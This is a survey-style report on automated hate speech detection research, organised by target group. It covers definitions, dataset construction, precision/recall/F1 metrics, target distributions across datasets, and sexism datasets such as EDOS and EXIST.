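# Online hate speech research by target group: gender, religion, race and immigration status

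## What hate speech detection is and what counts as a target

Hate speech detection is the task of deciding, by computer program, whether a piece of text attacks people for belonging to a group. Social media companies want such programs because their users post far more than human moderators can read, and social scientists use them to measure abuse across millions of posts. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) point out in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* that simple keyword filters can cope with profanity but not with subtler expressions of hatred. Researchers first framed the task in the early 2010s, and much of the work since then has dealt with one kind of target at a time, such as women, Muslims or immigrants, although platforms have to catch hate against anyone.

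### Why the target is part of the definition

The working definition that the United Nations adopted in 2019, published on its *Understanding hate speech* page, describes hate speech as any communication, in speech, writing or behaviour, that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group "on the basis of who they are". The definition lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender as examples, and leaves the list open by ending it with "other identity factor".

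The page adds two clarifications that affect how posts are labelled. First, the identity can be real or perceived, so a post that abuses a Sikh man because its writer thinks he is Muslim still counts. Second, only people can be targets, so the definition covers a post calling believers dirty but not ridicule of a doctrine or a government.

Hostility that doesn't target a group is some other kind of abuse. A post that calls a stranger an idiot, for example, is an insult. Toxicity is a broader category. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines it as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. (Jigsaw is the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API, a free tool that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1.) A comment can be toxic without mentioning a group. Cyberbullying usually targets one particular person, whom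 the bully attacks repeatedly and from a stronger position. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* that one message is not enough to identify it. Researchers usually judge hate speech, by contrast, one post at a time.

These categories overlap. A string of racist messages to one classmate is both cyberbullying and hate speech. But hate speech doesn't have to be rude or repeated. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) gives a mild example, a sentence saying that people of a certain religion should not be allowed inside. The sentence contains no swearing and singles out no individual, but it is hateful because it would exclude people for their religion.

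Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, reached the same conclusion by breaking definitions into their elements. They collected 20 definitions from research papers, platform rules, official documents and two chatbots, and found 14 recurring elements. Three of the most common are a form of communication, a target and some problematic content. Together, these describe offensive language, and the description becomes one of hate speech only with a fourth element, that the attack is motivated by characteristics attributed to a group and shared among its members.

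Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) built a similar test into *xList-Hate*, a system that asks a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, ten yes-or-no questions about a post. The first is whether the post targets someone for a protected characteristic, a trait such as race or religion that laws and platform rules shield from attack. If the answer is no, they don't count the post as hate speech, even if it is abusive.

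Much research has ignored the distinction between hate speech and language that is merely offensive or toxic. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues criticized many studies for conflating hate speech with offensive language, and they sorted tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Jigsaw's Perspective API. Some of those papers used its toxicity scores to answer questions about hate speech without acknowledging the difference. Jigsaw will shut the tool down at the end of 2026, but findings based on it will remain in the literature.

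Hate speech has no universally accepted definition. The United Nations notes that international human rights law contains none, and the UN's own definition is deliberately broader than the incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence that such law prohibits. National laws also differ. *HatePRISM* (2025) compared 14 countries and found that only 43% had a specific definition of online hate speech. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) examined 135 datasets of labelled posts and found that the creators of 71 had borrowed a definition, those of 41 had written their own, and those of 23 had reported none.

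Researchers disagree about what to do about this. In an earlier review of 64 datasets, Poletto and colleagues (2021) called for shared frameworks and benchmarks. Wang and colleagues think a complete definition may be impossible and would rather have each team write down its assumptions and values. Shared frameworks would help in comparing detectors across target groups, since two scores are hard to compare if the tests defined "hateful" differently. But writing down assumptions is probably more realistic, because researchers disagree about definitions even within the work on each target. Either way, a dataset without a definition is hard to defend.

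### Four target categories and their blurred edges

A target group is the group of people a post attacks, such as women or Jews. A target category is the kind of trait that defines the group. The categories in this report are race, gender, religion and immigration status. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) found that the first three were the most common in datasets.

Gender covers attacks on people for being women, and less often for being men or transgender. Religion covers attacks on people for their faith or lack of one. This research usually defines race broadly, to include colour, ethnic origin and descent. Immigration status covers attacks on people for being migrants, refugees or asylum seekers.

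Immigration status fits slightly less easily than the other three categories. The United Nations definition lists race, religion and gender, but it can cover immigration status only through the list's open-ended wording or through nationality and descent. Many definitions also refer to "inherent" characteristics, and immigration status is not inherent in the way that skin colour is. A refugee can become a citizen, although people may continue to abuse her as a refugee.

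Real posts can fit more than one of these categories. Suppose someone writes that the Arabs praying down the road need watching. "Arab" is an ethnic term, but the mention of prayer suggests that the writer means Muslims and treats the two words as interchangeable, even though many Arabs are Christians and most Muslims are not Arabs. An annotator, the person or model that labels the post, could reasonably choose race or religion.

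Hate speech against Jews can be hard to classify as racial or religious because Jews are both a religious community and a people. A post claiming that Jews only give jobs to each other has nothing to do with belief or worship, and it would insult a Jewish atheist as much as a rabbi. British guidance shows how arbitrary the classification can look. Neighbourhood Watch's *Racist or religious hate crimes and incidents* places Jews and Sikhs among racial groups and Muslims among religious ones. In cases involving any of these three groups, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, asks for careful thought about whether to allege racial hostility, religious hostility or both.

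Whether hatred is classed as racial or religious matters in court. According to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), prosecutors in a case of stirring up religious hatred must prove both threatening words or behaviour and intent, and the accused can use a free-expression defence that doesn't exist for the racial offence.

Immigrants and ethnic minorities can also be hard to separate as targets. For example, a reply might tell a British Asian woman from Leicester to go back where she came from. The words are about migration, but the writer has presumably gone by her appearance or her name. "Perceived" identity matters here because the writer has attacked a citizen as an immigrant. The Neighbourhood Watch guidance avoids the problem by counting refugees and asylum seekers as racial groups. When Yu and colleagues checked posts by hand, they had a related difficulty separating nationality from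 race because the two were so close, and at least one earlier team of annotators had reported similar trouble.

Gender tends to overlap with the other categories rather than get confused with them. A post mocking women in headscarves attacks its targets as women and as Muslims, so neither label alone is adequate. In 24 of the datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, annotators had to choose one of several mutually exclusive labels, so they could not properly record such combined identities. A dataset's title is therefore a poor guide to its contents. Some posts in a "religion" dataset may be very similar to posts in a "race" dataset, and two "race" datasets may have little in common.

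### Building a detector

A detector, or classifier, is a program that decides whether a post is hateful. Building one starts with collecting posts, most often from X (formerly Twitter), the source of 70 of the 135 datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey. Since most posts are harmless, annotators would have to read thousands of harmless ones in a random sample. Researchers therefore usually look for posts that are more likely to be hateful. For 73 datasets they searched by keyword or hashtag, and for others they collected messages sent to likely victims or written by particular high-profile users.

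Searching for posts by keyword saves a lot of labour, but it also affects which kinds of hate speech the dataset includes. If a team searches for slurs against one group, its dataset will be full of those slurs and may miss a conspiracy theory about Jews written in polite language.

Next, the team writes guidelines on what counts as hateful. These can be prescriptive, with one interpretation that everyone must apply, or descriptive, to record how people's judgements differ. Annotators then label the posts. For 34 datasets, they made a single yes-or-no decision. For 54, they used a hierarchy, which typically starts with whether a post is hateful and then moves to finer questions, such as whom it attacks.

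Several annotators usually read each post, and they often disagree. Researchers settled disagreements by majority vote in 48 datasets and discarded the disputed posts in nine. A vote hides the outvoted annotators' reasons, which may be good ones if those annotators belong to the group under attack, and discarding disputed posts removes the hard cases. For more than half of the datasets, readers can't check who the annotators were, because researchers reported nothing about their age, gender or background.

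Researchers then train a program on the labelled posts until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The program therefore learns the annotators' idea of hate, along with any quirks in how the posts were collected. The earliest tools were keyword lists and programs that counted words or short strings of letters. Around 2019, researchers turned to BERT and similar neural networks, which had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text to interpret each word in its context. With LLMs, researchers can now skip the training on labelled posts and ask a model in a written prompt whether a post is hateful.

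A researcher who prompts an LLM to detect hate speech is still choosing a definition, even if she lets the model supply it. Melis and colleagues gave three small open LLMs differently worded definitions and had them judge posts from three datasets. The wording changed the results, but not consistently. In some cases a more detailed definition led a model to miss less hate, and in others it mainly reduced false alarms. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact scores are of little interest now.

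In the last step, the team runs the detector on labelled posts set aside before training and compares its answers with the annotators' labels. This test is fair only if future posts resemble the ones set aside, which came from the same searches and annotators as the training data. Yin and Zubiaga found that this assumption often fails, with scores dropping sharply when researchers test a detector on another team's dataset.

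### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the share of posts a detector labels correctly, is close to useless for evaluating hate speech detection. Zhang and Luo (2018), in *Hate Speech Detection*, warned that high accuracy on the plentiful harmless posts can hide poor performance on the rare hateful ones. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) lists this imbalance among the field's persistent problems. In an invented test of 100 posts, ten of them hateful, a detector that labelled every post harmless would be 90% accurate but miss all the hateful posts.

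| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful post | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless post | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The detector labels 6 + 84 = 90 posts correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. But a program that never flags anything would also be 90% accurate.

Precision and recall distinguish the two kinds of error. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 6 out of 12, or 0.50. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags, here 6 out of 10, or 0.60. Low precision means harmless posts get flagged, and low recall means hateful posts stay up. There is usually a trade-off, since a detector that flags more readily tends to catch more hate but also raise more false alarms.

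F1 combines the two in a single number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / 1.10 ≈ 0.55

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector can't make up for terrible recall with excellent precision.

For the harmless posts, the detector let 88 posts pass, of which 84 were harmless (precision 0.95). Those 84 were among 90 harmless posts in total (recall 0.93), so the F1 is 0.94. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores, (0.55 + 0.94) / 2 ≈ 0.74, so the ten hateful posts count as much as the ninety harmless ones. The program that never flags anything has an F1 of 0 on hateful posts and 0.95 on harmless ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

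All of these figures pool the hateful posts, whichever group they attack. Suppose six of the ten attack women and four attack immigrants, and the six the detector caught are the ones attacking women. Its overall recall is still 0.60, but its recall is 1.00 for posts attacking women and zero for posts attacking immigrants.

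## How the research divided by target group

One of the first papers on detecting hate speech already divided it by target. In *Detecting Hate Speech on the World Wide Web*, Warner and Hirschberg (2012) defined hate speech broadly, as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Their annotators had labels for hate against several groups, but their detector looked only for antisemitism.

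### A detector for each stereotype

Warner and Hirschberg thought that hate speech relied on well-known stereotypes, each with its own vocabulary. In their examples, people attacking Jews wrote about money, banking and the media; those attacking Hispanics wrote about border crossing and legal papers; and those attacking African Americans wrote about unemployment and single parents. They concluded that modeling all hate speech would first require modeling each stereotype separately.

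They also had plenty of antisemitic text to start with. The American Jewish Congress had given them a list of 452 web addresses, and many of the sites were antisemitic. From these sites they took about 9,000 paragraphs containing words such as "Jewish", "rabbi" or "Israel".

Annotators could give each paragraph one or more of seven labels: antisemitic, anti-Black, anti-Asian, anti-woman, anti-Muslim, anti-immigrant and other hate. The labels therefore already covered gender, religion, race and immigration status in 2012. But every paragraph contained a word related to Jews or Israel, so the other six labels could only record hate that appeared alongside such a word. The two researchers checked agreement between annotators only for the antisemitic label, and they admitted that the anti-immigrant label may have confused people.

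Three annotators labelled 1,000 paragraphs, and one of the researchers then corrected labels that looked inconsistent. Judging by the published error rates, the correction raised the number of paragraphs labelled antisemitic from about 60 to about 90. On the corrected labels, the best detector had a precision of 0.68, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.63, the same F1 as two of the annotators. On the uncorrected labels, the same kind of detector had a recall of only 0.07.

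The best detector used only 13 single words. The strongest was "television", because the data contained many conspiracy theories about Jews and television. In a fuller version, the strongest sign that a paragraph was *not* antisemitic was the word "black". That is reasonable for a program that only has to find antisemitism, but it would be a problem for one that also had to find racism against Black people.

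Warner and Hirschberg built a detector for one target group, but they didn't build one for another group or a general one for comparison. Their experiment therefore didn't test whether each stereotype has its own vocabulary, though the idea is plausible.

Silva, Mondal and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing the Targets of Hate in Online Social Media*, searched for sentence templates such as "I hate ..." and counted the targets people named after the verb, instead of picking a group in advance. This is a good way to find out whom people openly say they hate, but it misses plenty of hate speech that takes other forms, such as a post claiming that refugees only come for the benefits.

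### What 492 datasets target

Yu and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers on hateful communication, in which they included cyberbullying, toxicity and offensive language as well as hate speech. They found 2,533 papers and kept the 341 that introduced a new dataset suitable for training a detector. These papers contained 492 datasets. The preprint came out in 2024 and the journal version in 2025, but the search stopped in March 2022, so the counts are now more than four years old.

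For each dataset, they noted which groups the paper named in its definition of hate or in its account of how the team collected and labelled posts.

| Target named | Datasets | Share of all 492 | Share of the 314 that name a target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Race | 188 | 38% | 60% |
| Gender | 172 | 35% | 55% |
| Religion | 158 | 32% | 50% |
| Sexuality | 110 | 22% | 35% |
| Political affiliation | 92 | 19% | 29% |
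| No stated target | 178 | 36% | – |

The shares don't add up to 100% because a dataset can cover several targets. The five categories in the table total 720 mentions across 314 datasets, an average of more than two per dataset, so a dataset that covers race probably covers another target as well.

The strands are smaller than the table suggests, because many datasets that mention a target group are not devoted to it. Yu and colleagues also sorted the datasets by topic and placed only 13 under sexism, although 172 named gender. Most of the others covered broader topics, such as hate speech or abuse, and listed gender among the possible targets.

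Only 23 of the 492 datasets date from before 2017. Since then, researchers have paid more attention to targets beyond race, gender and religion, and more datasets cover several targets at once. Age, body image and social class were still rare targets in 2022.

Immigration status isn't in the table because the review has no category for it, though it has others such as nationality, class and political affiliation. Any dataset about refugees would presumably have been counted under race, nationality or "other". In a word list later in the study, Yu and colleagues split terms for immigrants between categories, putting "illegal immigrants" under nationality and "border jumper" under race, and they left out "refugee" and "migrant". Researchers have studied hate against immigrants, but this count doesn't measure how much of that research exists.

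### Why the main target varies by language

The most common target depends on the language of the dataset. Yu and colleagues found that race came first in English, German, Italian and Portuguese. Gender came first in Spanish, French and the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use online. Religion came first in Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian, and was one of the main targets in Bengali and Urdu.

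Yu and colleagues suggest that local culture and politics may explain the pattern. Islamophobia, for instance, was a major focus in languages of Muslim-majority countries. Most datasets in languages other than English come from countries where the language is official, which supports this explanation. Russian datasets mainly come from Russia, and Bengali ones from Bangladesh. Definitions in French and Spanish papers also put more emphasis on gender, while those in Arabic papers put more on race and religion, so the teams had chosen different targets before they collected any posts.

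But a dataset in one language may not represent all the countries where people speak it. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) used location data from tweets to estimate where the posts in English, Arabic and Spanish datasets came from. A few countries supplied a disproportionate share, and in English these were the United States and the United Kingdom. The prominence of race in English datasets may therefore reflect those two countries more than it reflects English speakers in Nigeria or India.

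Shared tasks are another possible explanation. In a shared task, many teams compete to build the best system on the same dataset, so the organisers' choice of target can occupy many researchers for a year or more. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) lists 28 English datasets, ten of which came from shared tasks. The 2018 IberEval workshop, which covers the languages of Spain and Portugal, ran a shared task on misogyny. The review by Yu and colleagues includes only 29 Spanish datasets and 22 French ones, so a few shared tasks could be enough to put gender first in those languages. Shared tasks can't fully explain the pattern, though, because the Italian workshop EVALITA also ran one on misogyny, in 2020, and race still came first in Italian.

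Funding may also matter, but there is little evidence either way. Yu and colleagues recorded the countries where researchers worked but not who funded them. The closest example is the 2012 antisemitism detector, to which a Jewish organisation contributed the list of websites rather than money.

The review's methods could also have affected the pattern. The review covers only papers in English, so it leaves out work that French or Turkish researchers publish in their own languages. It also has no category for immigration status, so some of the German and Italian work under "race" may be about migrants.

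Local politics probably best explains the focus on religion, which recurs in several languages spoken in different countries. The numbers for Spanish and French are so small that a few shared tasks or active teams might account for the focus on gender in those languages.

### Conceptualised, operationalised and detected targets

A paper can name a target group that hardly appears in its data. To study this, Yu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of target. Conceptualised targets are the groups researchers name in their definition of hate. Operationalised targets are those for which they take a practical step, such as searching for posts about the group or giving annotators a label for it. Detected targets are those that appear in the finished dataset, whether or not anyone planned for them.

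Suppose a team defines hate speech as attacks on people for their race, gender or religion. These three are the conceptualised targets. The team then collects posts by searching for insults against women and asks annotators to mark which posts attack women, so gender is the only operationalised target. Many of the posts are replies to left-wing women in parliament and attack socialists as much as women. Political affiliation is therefore a detected target, although the team did not plan to study it.

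A detector trained on this dataset might flag ordinary criticism of socialists, because such criticism so often came with misogyny in the training data. It could also miss attacks on Muslims, because it would have seen almost none, although readers of the paper's definition would expect it to catch them.

Yu and colleagues compared the targets named in the definitions of 15 widely used English datasets with the targets labelled in the data. The two matched in only three datasets. In seven, the definition named targets but annotators did not label them, typically marking posts only as hateful or not. This is probably because labelling targets takes extra time and many shared tasks require only a yes-or-no answer. Another three datasets covered general abuse or toxicity and named no targets.

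In the remaining two studies, the researchers operationalised more targets than they had conceptualised. One team set out to study hate against immigrants but added politicians as a target after finding so much discussion of them in its data.

These results make the table of 492 datasets seem less reliable. In that table, Yu and colleagues merged conceptualised and operationalised targets because the two were often hard to tell apart in the papers. A dataset counts towards the 38% for race even if race appears only in a list in its definition. If the 15 datasets are at all typical, many of the 188 datasets counted under race have no labels showing which posts are about race.

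Yu and colleagues identified the detected targets by searching the hateful posts in the 15 datasets for words associated with each category. In the datasets with declared targets, each undeclared category appeared in 1% to 16% of the hateful posts. In the three datasets without declared targets, each category appeared in 1% to 33% of them.

The three datasets whose labels matched their definitions also had a higher share of posts about the declared targets. Targets that researchers had defined but not labelled were often rare or missing. Yu and colleagues think labelling a target keeps everyone building the dataset aware of it. That may be right, but a team that labels a target has probably also searched for posts about it, and three datasets are too few to separate the two explanations.

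The word list is the weakest part of the study. It came partly from Hatebase, a website where users submit hateful terms. A match shows only that a post contains a listed word, not that the post attacks the group the word refers to. The list includes "woman" and "girl", so a hateful post about Muslims that mentions a girl also counts towards gender.

Yu and colleagues checked the list by hand on 33 posts, three for each category, and found that it identified the right target in 21 (64%), although they report an average precision of 68%. With so few posts, the true figure could be anywhere from just under half to more than three quarters. They didn't measure recall, so nobody knows how many targets the list missed. The list lacked the most common words for immigrants, so it probably missed much of the hate against them in HatEval, one of the 15 datasets, which covers immigrants and women.

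The 16% figure is therefore only a rough estimate. The finding that just three of the 15 datasets matched is firmer, because three researchers read the papers separately and then resolved their disagreements. But they chose datasets that were well known and easy to obtain, so the proportion may not hold for the several hundred others.

### The same division in the social sciences

Computer scientists and social scientists both study online hate speech, but social scientists are often more interested in who spreads it and what effects it has than in detecting it. *Interdisciplinarity of scientific production on hate speech and social media*, a study of publications from 2001 to 2020, found that these two fields dominated and that interest began to rise in 2017. The number of datasets began to grow quickly at about the same time.

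Matarín Rodríguez-Peral, Gómez Franco and Rodríguez-Peral Bustos (2025), in *Propagation of Hate Speech on Social Network X*, reviewed 98 journal articles about X. They describe how research began with detection and monitoring and then divided by target group, with some researchers studying sexist hate, others racist hate and others hate against sexual minorities. Content analysis was the most common technique, used 58 times, followed by machine learning, used 41 times. Interviews and surveys were each used only six times.

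The articles' keywords roughly indicate which targets interested researchers. Of 399 keywords, nine were "gender", seven were "racism", and "Islamophobia", "sexism" and "refugees" appeared about four times each. "Immigration" appeared once, although Matarín Rodríguez-Peral and colleagues consider immigrants one of the groups that suffer most from such attacks. These counts are small, and some articles on immigrants may have used the keyword "racism" instead. Still, immigration status rarely appears among the keywords, much as in the count of datasets.

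The 98 articles had 200 authors, only 12 of whom wrote more than one of the articles. In this sample, the strands don't seem to consist of settled groups of specialists. But the sample comes from a single database and leaves out 68 articles that were not open access. The search also used the phrase "hate speech", so it could miss an article on misogyny or Islamophobia that never uses the phrase. Work within a single strand is probably the most likely to be missed this way.

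Other reviews divide the subject slightly differently. *The eradication of hate speech on social media* (Gracia-Calandín and Suárez-Montoya, 2023) covers 74 articles on preventing and removing hate speech. Most dealt with religion, racism, political slurs, misogyny or attacks on LGBTI people. Immigrants were again not a separate category.

Some reviews now cover only one kind of target. In *Social media platforms and the spreading of hate speech*, Clausen, Frischlich and Mayer (2026) found 145 papers just on hate against sexual and gender minorities. Much of that research was about building datasets and detectors, as in the field as a whole.

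### Counts since 2022

Newer counts of datasets exist, but they are smaller and don't sort the datasets by target in the same way. Wang and colleagues collected 135 datasets in 36 languages, including work found in searches up to February 2025. They started from a public catalogue and added to it with general searches, leaving "racism" and "sexism" out of their search terms so as not to favour particular kinds of hate. This choice makes their collection a poor guide to the size of each strand of research.

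Tonneau and colleagues found that the bias towards English had been falling steadily, but Wang and colleagues found that the share of English datasets had stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues attributed the difference to how each team searched. Race is the most common target in English datasets, so if English keeps its share, race will probably remain the most common target overall.

*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* sorts its 28 English datasets, which date from 2016 to 2023. Eleven treat hate speech as a general concept. Nine deal with particular kinds: eight cover misogyny, three of which also cover racism, and one covers Islamophobia. Misogyny is therefore the most common specialised topic in this small collection, whereas race is the most common target in the much larger review. The survey rates the nine specialised datasets as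 not very useful for training a general detector, but better at capturing the nuances of the hate they cover.

Datasets that label many target groups can still cover them unevenly. HateXplain, a popular English dataset, records which group each post attacks. According to *PersonaHate* (2026), HateXplain's three most common groups account for 44.4% of the labelled posts and its ten least common for only 2.7% combined, so a detector trained on it has few examples of attacks on those ten groups to learn from.

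Some recent work does at least include immigration status. *SoftHateBench* (2026), a set of 18,980 texts for testing moderation systems, divides hate speech into seven domains, including migration, ethnicity, gender and religion. The texts cover 28 target groups, each with at least 20 examples. Twenty is a small sample, but it is enough to show whether a detector misses nearly everything aimed at a group.

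## Gender: datasets of misogyny and sexism

Researchers who build a dataset about hate against women must first decide whether to study misogyny or sexism. Misogyny is hostility towards women. Sexism is broader and includes beliefs in women's inferiority that people can express politely, or even as praise. The first shared tasks on hate against women covered misogyny, while two popular later ones, EDOS and EXIST, cover sexism.

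### Where misogyny ends and sexism begins

Psychologists distinguish hostile sexism, such as despising women, from benevolent sexism, such as thinking women are pure and need men's protection. Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Call me sexist, but* that benevolent attitudes are still belittling. Some psychological questionnaires also measure subtler hostility, such as denying that women still face discrimination or resenting their demands.

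In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) chose sexism as the subject of EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism) because subtle prejudice can also substantially harm women. They define sexist content as any explicit or implicit abuse directed at women because of their gender, or because of their gender combined with another characteristic. A post mocking Muslim women in particular therefore counts as sexist.

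EXIST (sEXism Identification in Social neTworks) is a series of shared tasks on English and Spanish posts. According to *AI-UPV at EXIST 2023* (2023), a tweet is labelled sexist if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour, so a woman's complaint about harassment gets the same yes-or-no label as a tweet that harasses her.

The table applies the three definitions to the same posts.

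| Post | Misogyny only | EDOS | EXIST tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man writes that he hates women | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A man writes that women are fragile and need looking after | No | Yes | Yes |
| A woman writes that a stranger touched her on the train | No | No | Yes |

The yes-or-no label in EXIST groups direct sexism with posts that report or criticize sexism, so a moderation system trained only on that label would learn to flag women who report harassment. A second label, for the intention of the post's author, separates these categories, but detectors are much worse at predicting it.

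The narrow definition probably suits a hate speech detector best. Under the United Nations definition, a remark about women needing protection is at best a borderline case of hate speech. But a platform that wants women to feel welcome may have good reason to look for such remarks as well as hate speech.

### Tweets, questionnaires and Reddit threads

Waseem and Hovy's 2016 dataset of tweets included a label for sexism, but the first shared tasks on hostility against women came in 2018, when the IberEval workshop ran Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI) on English and Spanish tweets and the EVALITA workshop ran it on English and Italian tweets. Teams built systems to classify whether a tweet was misogynous, what kind of misogyny it contained, and whether it attacked a particular woman or women in general. In 2019, HatEval combined tweets about women with tweets about immigrants.

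Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, credits shared tasks with driving most of the research on misogyny. These tasks gave researchers labelled posts and finer categories, such as stereotyping, objectification, dominance and threats of violence.

Samory and colleagues thought that earlier datasets each covered only part of sexism and mostly neglected what psychologists mean by the word. So they started from psychological questionnaires, in which people say how far they agree with statements about men and women. They collected 941 statements and removed duplicates and those too specific to one country, culture or gender, leaving 764. Of these, 536 were sexist and 228 were not.

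Five crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, judged each statement. The majority agreed with the questionnaires on 743 of the 764 statements. Most of the other 21 expressed benevolent sexism or sexism against men. People apparently recognise sexism very well when it is stated in one clear sentence, and are most likely to miss it when it is polite.

Samory and colleagues sorted sexist opinions into four categories: expectations about behaviour, stereotypes and comparisons, endorsement of inequality, and denial of inequality or rejection of feminism. To test the categories, they had crowdworkers sort 91 sexist statements. A majority of the crowdworkers agreed on a category for 78 statements, and their choice matched the researchers' for 63 of those. Most mismatches were in the last two categories, which contained few statements.

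Questionnaires measure attitudes, so they don't cover messages that contain a sexist insult but no opinion. For these messages, the team added categories for sexist phrasing, separate from ordinary rudeness.

Crowdworkers then edited sexist messages as little as possible so that they were no longer sexist. An edit might change "women can't drive" to "women can drive". Detectors did far worse on the edited messages, even when these came from the same kind of data as their training posts, because they had learned a narrow set of words that often appear in sexist posts. Adding edited messages and more varied data to the training set made the detectors more reliable.

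Guest and colleagues (2021) hired and trained annotators to get better labels, since untrained crowdworkers had struggled to identify misogyny in earlier research. Their dataset has 6,567 labelled Reddit posts and comments. Most were not misogynistic, and their detector had an accuracy of 0.93 but an F1 of only 0.43.

### One comment through the three levels of EDOS

The EDOS dataset contains 20,000 comments posted between August 2016 and October 2018. Half come from Reddit and half from Gab, a network that presents itself as a free-speech rival to Twitter and Facebook and is hospitable to the far right. The Reddit comments come from 24 forums for groups such as men's rights activists and incels, who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships.

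Kirk and colleagues used six methods to select the comments because a single method, such as a keyword search, would have biased the data. One method picked comments on which Perspective API and a specially trained sexism detector strongly disagreed.

All 19 annotators were women. The organisers chose women to reduce bias and to involve the people whom sexism harms, and accepted only those who passed a test of 200 comments. Three annotators labelled each comment. If they disagreed on whether it was sexist, an expert decided.

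The first level of labels marks each comment as sexist or not sexist, and 24% of the comments are sexist. The second level divides the sexist comments into four categories.

| Category | What it covers | Share of sexist comments |
|---|---|---:|
| Threats, plans to harm and incitement | Threatening women or encouraging others to harm them | 9% |
| Derogation | Openly insulting, dehumanising or objectifying women | 47% |
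| Animosity | Implicit sexism, stereotypes, casual gendered insults and belittling compliments | 34% |
| Prejudiced discussion | Denying discrimination or justifying mistreatment | 10% |

The third level splits the four categories into 11 narrower types, which the organisers call vectors.

A user might write that women are too sweet to have to worry about money. At the first level, annotators decide whether this is explicit or implicit abuse directed at women because of their gender. The comment is sexist because it treats all women as unsuited to a practical task.

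At the second level, the comment counts as animosity because it presents prejudice as kindness. It contains no threat, no open insult and no claim that discrimination is a myth.

The third level divides animosity into four types: casual gendered insults, claims of fixed differences between the sexes, backhanded compliments, and condescending advice. The comment praises women while implying that they are helpless, so "backhanded compliment" fits best. An annotator could also argue for labeling it a claim of fixed differences.

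The comment would be derogation if the user had instead written that women are hopeless with money, and prejudiced discussion if he had written that husbands should therefore control the bank accounts. All three versions express much the same belief, and a yes-or-no label would not distinguish them. Kirk and colleagues wanted finer labels so that moderators, and the users they moderate, could see why a detector had flagged something.

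Detectors performed much worse at the finer levels. The organisers' best baseline, a BERT-type model also trained on two million unlabelled comments from Reddit and Gab, had a macro-F1 of 0.82 at the first level, 0.59 at the second and 0.32 at the third. These 2023 scores are now dated, but one cause of the drop is that some categories have few examples. Only 91 of the 4,854 sexist comments are backhanded compliments, with just 18 in the test set. The EDOS definition covers benevolent sexism, but the dataset has hardly any of it, probably because the comments came from communities where open hostility is normal.

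EDOS also shows how a dataset about one target labels attacks on others. Of the 15,146 comments labelled "not sexist", 2,098 attacked some other target, according to a majority of the annotators. These labels are correct, but a detector trained on them learns not to flag racist and antisemitic comments.

### EXIST: from tweets to memes and videos

EXIST began in 2021, and its first two editions covered only text. The organisers added the intention label in 2023, memes in 2024 and TikTok videos in 2025. In 2026 they dropped tweets and kept memes and videos.

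Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of 10,034 tweets, about 5,000 memes and 3,198 videos in *Overview of EXIST 2025*. They found the tweets by searching for expressions often used to belittle women and for others less common in sexist posts. They took only one tweet per author and tested detectors on tweets posted after the training tweets, so a detector gains little by learning one person's style or a passing topic. They found the memes through Google Images and the videos through hashtags.

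Detectors have three tasks. The first is to decide whether a post is sexist, in EXIST's broad sense. The second is to identify the author's intention: direct, reported or judgemental for tweets, and direct or judgemental for memes and videos. The third is to assign one or more of five categories:

- **Ideological and inequality:** discrediting feminism, denying inequality or presenting men as the real victims
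- **Stereotyping and dominance:** claiming that women suit only certain roles or are inferior to men
- **Objectification:** treating women as objects or demanding that they look a certain way
- **Sexual violence:** sexual harassment, including unwanted suggestions and references to assault
- **Misogyny and non-sexual violence:** expressing hatred of women or encouraging other violence against them

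Misogyny is therefore only part of one category in EXIST, whereas it was the whole subject of AMI.

In 2025, 114 teams took part. The table gives the top-ranked system's F1 on sexist posts in the first task, next to the score for flagging every post as sexist.

| Type of post | Top-ranked system | Flagging everything |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tweets | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Memes | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Videos | 0.69 | 0.61 |

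The results for memes and videos are less impressive when compared with the second column. A score of 0.69 on videos is only 0.08 higher than the score from flagging every video. The team with the top video system analysed text, sound and images separately and found that text was the most useful, so detectors may make little use of what the videos show.

The top system for tweets used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a small open LLM that the team fine-tuned on EXIST data. The top system for memes used Claude 3.7. Both models are now old, so current ones could probably do better.

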